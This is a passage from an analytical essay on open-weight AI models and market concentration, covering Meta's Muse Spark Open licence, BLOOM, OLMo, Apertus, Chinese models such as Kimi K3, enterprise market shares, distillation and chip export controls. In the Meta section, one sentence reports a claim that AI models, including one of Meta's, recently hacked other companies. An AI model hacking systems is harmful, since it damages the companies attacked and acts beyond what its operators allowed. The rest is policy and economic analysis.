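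The new licence is stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert says a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to use the model in its products. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must keep to a list of permitted uses. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on those outputs. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

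*Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosting companies the day after release, and all five charged exactly what Meta had charged for Muse Spark 1.1. Hosts of an open model normally undercut one another. The revenue limit may give Meta some influence over their prices, or they may have copied Meta's price for the first day.

Zuckerberg explained the August releases in a 6,500-word essay. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes his warning that if labs building AI for companies and governments take the lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". He also defended distillation, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. That principle is hard to reconcile with a licence that puts conditions on Muse Spark Open's outputs.

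Other motives are apparent. Meta was trying to influence policy in Washington and had signed a public letter about open weights in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions for helping foreign labs. Patience saw mainly a strategy for distributing Meta's AI on hardware the company does not control. The old worry about Apple fits this reading, although Apple helped adapt Muse Spark Open to its own computers.

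Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected on safety grounds. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. His argument applies to building such systems, whether or not Meta publishes them.

### Whether openness serves large firms

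The most developed criticism of Meta's strategy predates Muse. In 2024, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West published *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* in Nature. They accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but argue that this alone doesn't spread power, because large firms keep the compute, the data and much of the influence over the tools. They add that these firms can gain from outsiders' unpaid work and use talk of openness to resist regulation. Llama is a good test of each part of this argument.

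They are clearly right about compute. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the usual estimate, training its 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 600 times as many as EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B required. Downloading Llama 3.1 did not give anyone the means to train its successor, and companies that wanted to run the full model mostly had to rent chips from the big cloud providers.

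Meta also became more secretive about data as Llama became more commercial. The first LLaMA paper listed the model's data sources and their proportions, including the pirated collection Books3. Within two months, Together and its partners used that list to build RedPajama, a public imitation of the dataset. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available material. Authors sued Meta over Books3 the month Llama 2 came out, which gave the company another reason not to disclose its data. Meta won the case in 2025, although the judge said the authors had made the wrong arguments and that others might succeed.

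The evidence about tools is mixed. Meta created PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, and handed it to an independent foundation in 2022. Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that Meta benefited when the whole industry used the same tools as its own engineers, because it could then easily bring outside work into its products. Meta continues this approach with Muse Spark Open by directing developers to PyTorch software for adapting it. But Meta's rivals also use PyTorch for free, and it did not keep Meta from falling behind them.

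Outsiders did useful work for Meta. In May 2023 a Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta was the one clear winner from the LLaMA leak, because it had gained a planet's worth of free labour. But the gains were hard to keep. The llama.cpp software that volunteers wrote for Meta's model soon ran other companies' models too, and developers used it to switch to Chinese models, which became more widely used than Llama.

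Widder, Whittaker and West are therefore right that Llama did not change who held the main sources of power. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that openness entrenches the company practising it. Meta had to rebuild its AI work in 2025, which it probably would not have needed to do if Llama had entrenched it. The cloud companies and Nvidia may have gained more than Meta, because they earn money whichever open model people run.

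Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future made a newer version of the criticism in August 2026. He agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones. This is too strong, since users would still save money and control their own copies. But his underlying worry is reasonable, because people who all rely on one company's models also depend on that company to keep making them.

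Supporters of open release can reply that published weights remain usable after their sponsor changes strategy. If Llama had been available only through an API, Meta could have shut off access when it launched Muse Spark. Under the Llama licence, Meta can end a user's rights if the user breaks the terms, and those rights end automatically if the user sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. The licence does not let Meta end them because its business strategy has changed. The reply therefore holds for existing models, but Llama's users, like Stable Diffusion's, still needed someone to train the next one.

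### What Llama's users kept and lost

Anyone who had downloaded Llama could keep using it after April 2026. Products built on it still worked, fine-tuned versions still belonged to the people who made them, and Meta's developer site still offers Llama 3 and Llama 4 with their documentation. Customers who rented Llama from a hosting company were less certain to keep access, because hosts drop older models when demand falls.

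Other companies could also improve Llama. Nvidia had already removed parts of the 405-billion-weight model to make one with 253 billion, then trained it further to reason step by step. Such work extends a model's useful life at a fraction of the original cost, but not indefinitely, because newer models start from better pre-training, which only a few organisations can pay for.

Meta released no new general-purpose open model for 16 months, from April 2025 to August 2026, so users did not get the improvements they had expected. Llama 4's training data ends in August 2024, and the model contains no information about later events unless a product supplies it. Meta was not fixing the weaknesses that users found, and Llama 4 fell further behind with every competing release.

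Companies that had built on Llama could move to another developer's open model, and common tools such as llama.cpp made the technical change fairly easy. But fine-tuning adjustments only work with the weights they were made for, so a company had to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the new model.

Those who waited for Meta got a much stronger model on different terms. A software company with $300 million in annual revenue and a million users is far below Llama's user limit but above the revenue limit for Muse Spark Open. It can keep selling its Llama product without asking Meta for approval, but it has to negotiate with Meta before adding the new model to that product.

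## BLOOM, OLMo and Apertus, models built with public or charitable money

Llama's users waited 16 months for a new open model while Meta changed its plans. A sponsor that does not need a profit might be more dependable, because it loses no sales by publishing a model. Three projects have relied on such sponsors. French public agencies supplied the computing time for BLOOM, a non-profit institute in Seattle builds OLMo, and Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre make Apertus.

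| | BLOOM | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2022 | November 2025 | September 2025 |
| Main funder | French state | Paul Allen's estate and foundation | Swiss state |
| Sizes, in weights | Six, from 560 million to 176 billion | 7 billion and 32 billion | 8 billion and 70 billion |
| Training text for the largest | 366 billion tokens | About 5.7 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute for the largest | 3.9 × 10²³ operations | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
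| Licence for the weights | Free, with 13 restrictions on use | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

The compute figures are estimates based on six operations per weight per token. By the same method, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took an estimated six times as much compute as Apertus.

### BLOOM and the French supercomputer

BLOOM began when Hugging Face and a group of language researchers in France received a grant of computing time, worth an estimated €3 million, on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer. They opened the project to others and called it BigScience. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report that more than 1,200 people registered and that hundreds contributed directly. They write that before BigScience, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models.

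BigScience governed itself through 30 working groups with their own chairs, and participants could join several. Participants also wrote an ethical charter that committed the project to diversity, openness and responsibility. Partly for this reason, BigScience trained BLOOM on 46 human languages at a time when most large models were trained mainly on English. Training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia chips. BigScience published its data, code and checkpoints, along with a log of what went wrong.

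The charter also shaped the licence. BigScience released the code under Apache 2.0, but the licence for the weights forbids 13 kinds of use, including giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The restrictions also apply to models that others make from BLOOM by fine-tuning or distillation. Because of these restrictions, BLOOM does not meet the Open Source AI Definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's testers thought BLOOM would probably pass under a different licence.

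In a Stanford comparison that Le Scao and colleagues reproduce, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 from 2020 but trailed newer closed models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The comparison tested only English, which understates what BLOOM could do, but BLOOM's performance in other languages was uneven. On a standard 100-point measure, its translations scored 45 from English to French and 1.3 from Swahili to Yoruba.

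BigScience was also unlucky with its timing. While BLOOM was training, DeepMind published evidence that large models should be trained on far more text than was usual, roughly 20 tokens per weight. By that rule BLOOM needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as it was trained on. The team added 25 billion tokens, but it could not start again with a smaller model and more text, as Meta did with LLaMA. BigScience was a temporary project and never trained a successor.

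### What others can do with OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, released its first OLMo models in February 2024. *OLMo* (2024) argues that scientists need full access to a language model to study its weaknesses, biases and risks. The project has since produced two more generations and now spells the name "Olmo".

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete release so far. Ai2 published the exact text used at each stage of training, the checkpoints, code and training logs. It also published smaller samples of the data for researchers who can't afford to work with trillions of tokens.

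With the training data, a user can look for the source of something the model writes. Ai2 built a tool for this called OLMoTrace, GeekWire reported. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool searches the training data for long runs of words that exactly match the answer, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the documents they appear in. The user can then judge whether those documents are trustworthy. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model produced the sentence because of them. Users of a closed model cannot check whether the words were in its training data.

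Published training data can also help settle scientific disputes. Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Some researchers found that meaningless rewards improved maths scores about as much as rewards for correct answers. One possible explanation was that the models' earlier training data included the test questions, but outsiders could not check because the developers had not published that data. Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, along with practice problems from which they had removed anything that overlapped with the earlier training data.

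Full publication has not made the models weak for their size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2, the previous generation, as competitive with GPT-4o mini, then one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 71% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, which had trained on about six times as much text. Olmo did worse than Qwen in coding and scored 58% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against Qwen's 67%. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released at about the same time, scored around 92% on a subset of those questions.

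### Ai2's money and staff in 2026

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to do research at a scale that costs companies billions of dollars a year. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money.

Microsoft then hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two leading researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo. Ai2 had about 200 staff, so most stayed, but it lost people who knew how to build its models. EleutherAI had also lost many of its leaders to companies.

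Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was also changing how it funded the institute. People who spoke to GeekWire said the $3.1 billion foundation, created under Allen's instructions, was replacing Ai2's general annual funding with grants for particular proposals, and they expected it to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. The foundation said it was still developing its plans, and Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes. Still, a charitable sponsor can evidently lose interest in open models even when it has no commercial reason to close them.

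Other sponsors have filled part of the gap. The US government's National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project in which Ai2 builds open models for science. Its new computing cluster started running in May. In November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open climate tool (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a tool*). Ai2 now relies partly on companies that sell chips and computing time to AI developers.

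Ai2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said in May that open models "remain fundamental" to its work. The institute released new software for training large models in October, but it announced no new flagship language model from September to November.

### Apertus and the rights of authors

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano. The ETH Board, which oversees the institutes, has also supported the wider project with about 20 million Swiss francs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it in languages other than English. The team published the weights, checkpoints, training code and scripts for rebuilding the data.

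The Apertus team also tried to respect the wishes of website owners. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should not collect. Most developers who respect the file follow the version that was in place when they collected the page. The Apertus team also applied the blocks on AI programs that were in place in January 2025 to older collections. If a newspaper had allowed collection in 2020 but blocked AI programs by January 2025, the team removed its 2020 pages.

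This still leaves it to authors to object, because the model can learn from any site whose owner never thought to do so. EleutherAI's Common Pile is stricter, since it contains only public domain and openly licensed text. But the Swiss method keeps much more data, and the same researchers found that models trained this way did almost as well on general knowledge. They did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where large publishers had opted out.

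To keep the model from repeating its sources word for word, the team used a method called the Goldfish objective. Training normally corrects the model's guess at every token in a passage. The Goldfish objective skips a small fraction of the tokens, and it skips the same ones whenever the passage appears again. Because the model is never directly trained to predict those tokens, it tends to depart from the original text when reciting the passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely prevented exact copying, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training.

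The first version of Apertus was far behind the leading models in reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues tested the larger Apertus model on the 2025 mathematics competition, and it scored 0.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, scored about 95%. The test was particularly hard for Apertus because it had not been trained in long step-by-step reasoning. It scored 70% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 89% for Qwen 3 32B.

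Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, addressed some of these weaknesses. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* lists an optional reasoning mode, better tool use, and image and audio input. The team continued training the existing models, adding two trillion tokens for the larger one. CSCS (2026) promises regular updates over the coming years, which BigScience never offered.

### Who uses Apertus

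People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Ibrahim found real uses for the model, but also weaknesses on important tasks that make it less competitive. Download counts are a poor measure of regular use, because one person may download a model many times or never run it.

An in-house translation service in Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton, runs on a fine-tuned version of Apertus. Apertus has also improved at Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. The news article *Lia Rumantscha* reports that the main Romansh language organisation says its own translation system contributed to this improvement. Few companies would build a product for so small a market, so this is a good use of public money.

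ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about Zurich, shows the limits of this demand. Its developer, Liip, began running the chatbot's open-source version on Apertus 1.5 one day after the model's release. But Liip kept the main version on a closed OpenAI model, upgrading it to GPT-5.6 Luna.

Low use also leaves the Apertus team with little feedback for improving the model. In September 2026 the team found a partial remedy in Proton, a Swiss privacy company that will share feedback that users of its AI assistant choose to give (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026).

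### Mozilla's audit and the models it describes

Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the required data recipe. This seems to conflict with the record of these projects, since OLMo passed the Open Source Initiative's trial and Apertus comes with scripts for rebuilding its data. In the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises the Swiss for releasing "weights, data, training code". The finding and the praise can both be true only if the sixteen releases did not include Apertus. The audit is therefore best read as a finding about prominent models, which does not cover the few less prominent projects that publish their recipes.

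Mozilla also lists the ten points of the older definition of open-source software next to its verdict. Those points don't cover training data, so a model can have an acceptable software licence and still fail the AI definition. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* makes this distinction about the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report, half of which have an approved licence. BLOOM has the opposite problem, because its recipe is open but its licence is restrictive.

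Full publication does not guarantee clear documentation. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) assessed the public summary of Apertus's training data and gave the summary's general information section 82% for completeness but only 48% for clarity.

### Scrutiny without much market pressure

OLMo and Apertus give outsiders more to examine than any model from Mistral or Meta, but they put much less pressure on prices. Neither is good enough at difficult work for a customer to credibly threaten to leave OpenAI. Where they are good enough, as in translation, they compete with stronger open-weight models that are also free.

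These models may also influence companies by weakening a common argument. Developers have often said that they cannot build useful models while respecting everyone who objects to the use of their text. Regulators and courts can cite Apertus as a working counterexample, although companies can reply that its results are weak.

### Whether governments should pay for more

The budgets are tiny by industry standards. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's larger model in 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. That figure excludes most of the earlier experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can account for 82% of a training effort, which would bring the total to about $15 million. The entire five-year, $152 million grant from NSF and Nvidia would have covered about two and a half days of Anthropic's compute bill in the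 second quarter of 2026.

Supporters of public compute argue that the public gets more from each dollar when researchers share everything. A company's failed experiments usually stay secret, so its competitors repeat them. Ai2 argues that published data, checkpoints and methods spare other laboratories this expense. Apertus's developers, for example, tested their design by repeating part of OLMo 2's training and found it 30–40% more efficient.

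The market is also unlikely to pay for this work. According to the Open Source Initiative, open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. Public supercomputers could reduce dependence on the big cloud companies. BigScience and the Swiss team did not have to rent from Microsoft or accept a start-up's terms, as EleutherAI did, although the supercomputers they used still run on Nvidia's chips.

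The first objection to public funding is the cost of keeping up. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the share of a leading model's cost that a fixed yearly grant covers will be about 150 times smaller in the fifth year than in the first. A government would have to keep raising its spending steeply or accept that its models will fall further behind. Companies already give away stronger models, so public money may add little competition. Large firms can also use everything a public project publishes and then hire its best people, as Microsoft did. If a public project did catch up, nobody could recall the weights it published.

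These objections are strong against a public attempt to match the leading laboratories, but much weaker against projects the size of OLMo and Apertus. For a few million dollars a model, such projects support research and languages that companies neglect. The best argument for spending more is EleutherAI's case for GPT-NeoX-20B, that researchers cannot study large models' abilities in small ones. To learn how training produces those abilities, researchers also need a large model's training data. These needs would justify an occasional big training run, costing perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, even if the model attracted few customers.

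## DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and the measured effect on concentration

OLMo and Apertus gave researchers plenty to study but were no real alternative to OpenAI's models for difficult work. Chinese companies have come much closer to offering one. The main ones are DeepSeek, founded by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng; Alibaba, the shopping and cloud company that makes the Qwen models; and Moonshot AI, a start-up that makes the Kimi models. So many people now use these models that researchers can measure some of the effect of open release on concentration.

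### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an analysis that found R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. A week after the release, investors sold Nvidia's shares because they feared AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed. The price fell 17% in a day, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value.

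That reaction was out of proportion to what people did with the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but they usefully contrast R1 with two models from the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which can do many of the coding jobs that Anthropic's customers pay for.

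According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, under a slightly altered MIT licence. The licence required a company to display the name "Kimi K2" if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

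Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. Like R1, it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the network contains many separate blocks ("experts") and a small router picks a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Using only a few experts per token saves a lot of arithmetic, but the computer still has to hold all of them in memory.

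Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12, Sol on 19 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A developer can choose which benchmarks to publish, so independent results matter more. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reports that the comparison site Arena ranked K3 first for building web pages and level with Sol for general text.

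K3 did worse on professional knowledge work, where Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led by 92 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. With that lead, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

Investors reacted less sharply to K3 than they had to R1. Fortune (2026) reported that Asian markets sold off because K3 cast doubt on the idea that American companies could keep a big lead simply by outspending Chinese rivals on compute.

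### The weights and their licence

Moonshot published the weights by 27 July, as promised, and Willison (2026) noted their release that day. The files take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its training software, but not the training data.

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 is stricter than the one for K2. A company that sells customers access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months, must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The rule about displaying the name remains. Anyone may run K3 internally without asking, and smaller companies may build it into their products. Mistral's licence for Large 4, which came out three months later, restricts hosting companies in nearly the same words but has no revenue threshold.

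The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to take a share of their revenue. It also points out a risk for Moonshot, which is that the US government can forbid a contract with a Chinese company much more easily. When American hosts only downloaded a file, it was unclear whether the government could stop them.

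### How K3 limits what Anthropic can charge

Bloomberg and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build an online shop for an imaginary coffee company. Fable 5 and K3 did best. The job cost $48.99 with Fable 5 and $11.99 with K3. At K3's list price, which is 30% of Fable 5's, the same number of tokens would have cost $14.70, so K3 probably used fewer tokens too.

Suppose a web agency orders many such jobs and finds that Fable 5 fails 10 percentage points less often than K3. If each failure costs the agency $200 in staff time, Fable 5's extra reliability is worth $20 per job. The agency should pay at most $31.99 for Fable 5, which is K3's price of $11.99 plus $20. Fable 5 costs $48.99, so the agency should switch to K3 unless Anthropic cuts its price by about 35%.

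A bank might lose $1,000 from each failure. Fable 5's reliability would then be worth $100 per job, and the bank would pay up to $111.99. At the current price, the bank has no reason to switch to K3. The agency's threat to leave could still keep the bank's price down if Anthropic charges everyone the same, but Anthropic can keep the price of its best model high and sell a cheaper model to customers like the agency.

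Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open models to generic drugs, which push down the price of older treatments while drug companies charge more for new ones. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 costs about a sixtieth of what it did 45 months earlier, although better chips and software explain some of the fall.

Open models are not always cheap, however. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that a tiny difference in knowledge is not worth "10 to 20 times more" to most customers, but Fable 5's list price is only about three times K3's. Most of the seven companies hosting K3 on its first day charged the same as Moonshot. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold, the first such increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. Customers also still pay for the best models, and Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's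 annualised revenue at more than $65 billion that month.

### The cost of running K3

K3's weights alone fill six of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. A server with eight of these chips costs roughly half a million dollars, and a company that wants to serve many people at once needs several, which together cost millions. Most users will therefore rent K3 from a host, and the licence gives Moonshot a say over the bigger hosts.

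Moonshot could not keep up with demand. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. People who had not already subscribed had few ways to use the model until Moonshot released the weights a week later. Other companies could then add the capacity that Moonshot lacked.

### What downloads show

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) is the best study of who makes the open models people download. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its full records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

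Automated software keeps downloading old models long after people stop using them, so Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

| Home of the developer | Share of downloads, 2020–2025 | Share for models created August 2024 – August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated individuals | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| International and online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
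| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |

Before late 2022, American developers had more than 60% of downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI alone had between 40% and 60%. Stable Diffusion then drew in thousands of individuals and online groups, who published their own versions. Many of them adapt or repackage other developers' models. One group, which shrinks models to fit home computers, accounted for 16.4% of the most recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues also measured downloads with each adapted model credited to the developer of the original. By that measure, developers outside the top 20 still increased their share of downloads from about 20% to more than half.

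This is good evidence that open development became less concentrated, but weaker evidence about the future, since Longpre and colleagues warn that DeepSeek and Qwen may be creating a new concentration. Newer figures support that warning. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a Hugging Face report that gives Qwen 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen's six-month total exceeds all the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted over five years. Downloads have grown, but different counting methods probably explain much of the gap, because Hugging Face's public totals include repeated downloads.

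### Where the 88% figure comes from

Paid use is far more concentrated. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures put three providers' share of American enterprises' API use at 88%, a figure Kostanyan repeated in his World Economic Forum article.

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies for Menlo's annual report. Respondents reported how much of their AI work used each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI use and compared the results with published accounts. It estimated that Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a combined 88%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had 1%.

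Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which ranks first in the estimate. Kostanyan's employer, the open-model company Reflection, has the opposite interest, since it gains if readers think closed providers are too powerful. Neither fact makes the estimate wrong, but it is less solid than it looks when quoted. Tully and colleagues describe the same shares as spending in one place and use in another, and their method approximates spending. They also surveyed companies in November 2025, eight months before K3.

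Another investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), got a different ranking, with OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56%. It is uncertain which company leads, but in both surveys a few closed developers take most of the money.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which Longpre and colleagues also use. It is the sum of the squared market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and a market with ten equal firms scores 0.1. Using Menlo's figures, the index is 0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21², or about 0.28, before adding the small firms. Under America's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 0.18.

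The pattern is almost the opposite on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, which a large company with an Anthropic contract doesn't need. Longpre and colleagues also rejected OpenRouter's data because it overstates the use of models that have no API elsewhere.

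### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. For example, if the best open model on 1 May matched the leading model of 1 January, the gap that day was four months.

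Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, up from three in Epoch's previous study. The gap would be six months if Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one, instead of allowing for statistical uncertainty. Epoch says its figure may be too low, because open models do worse on tests that developers cannot see in advance and because closed developers do not always release their best models.

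Mozilla reached a similar figure from data on the length of tasks that models can handle. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and a model is rated by the length at which it succeeds half the time. Open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, so at any moment closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

These are averages over many abilities. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind, and Epoch found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. The gap also changes with every release. K3 nearly eliminated it in July, but developers of closed models have since brought out several stronger ones.

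### Why the measures disagree

Download counts give someone who tries a tiny model once on a laptop the same weight as a hospital that runs K3 for a year. Spending surveys leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, and they understate the use of cheaper models. If one company generates a million tokens with Fable 5 for $50 and another generates a million with K3 for $15, open models account for half of the use but only 23% of the spending.

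Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that open models account for 20% of use and 4% of revenue, which fits this explanation. If both figures are right, an average unit of use costs about one-sixth as much on an open model as on a closed one.

An open model can be nearly as capable as its competitor and much more popular for experiments yet earn little, and price is only part of the reason. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often. Developers who had given up on open models mostly blamed the work of setting up and maintaining them.

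For the counterweight argument, paid use is the best measure of who has commercial power, and it has changed the least. Capability shows whether customers could switch providers. A believable threat to switch can lower prices without changing market shares, so a provider may keep its 40% share by charging less. In surveys of spending, that provider would look the same as one whose customers have no choice.

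Download counts are most useful for judging whether new companies can enter the market, and there have been successes there. Tully and colleagues report that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer features. Cursor, which sells a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's, built its own model on a Chinese one.

### Why these companies publish

A shortage of chips gives Moonshot a practical reason to publish its models. Since 2022, American export controls have limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing a model lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. Moonshot gains recognition even when its models run on someone else's computers, and under the K3 licence it may also get part of the revenue.

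Publishing their models also helps these companies reach customers abroad. A European or American business may refuse to send its data to a Chinese company but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Few Americans had heard of Moonshot before programmers began using its open models. By June 2026 its recurring revenue was about $300 million a year, according to NDTV. Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue was more than 100 times as much.

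The Chinese government encourages open-source AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. State media celebrate the results, as in People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). But the government does not seem to require companies to open their models, since Alibaba has kept several of its best ones closed.

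### Distillation and chips

American companies and officials argue that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to copying. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of industrial-scale distillation, by using millions of exchanges with American models as training data. In September 2026, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

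Chinese officials replied in talks in July that distillation was a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

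The second view seems more likely. Distillation can't do much without a strong base model, and Moonshot AI has published technical advances of its own. In its release statement, *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day"), the company says it worked with limited compute and got about 2.5 times as much ability from each unit of it as with an earlier Kimi model. Still, if Chinese open models depend even partly on American closed ones, closed developers could slow their competitors by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect outputs.

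Chips give the US government a stronger form of control. Chinese developers have obtained some restricted chips through smugglers and rented others in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

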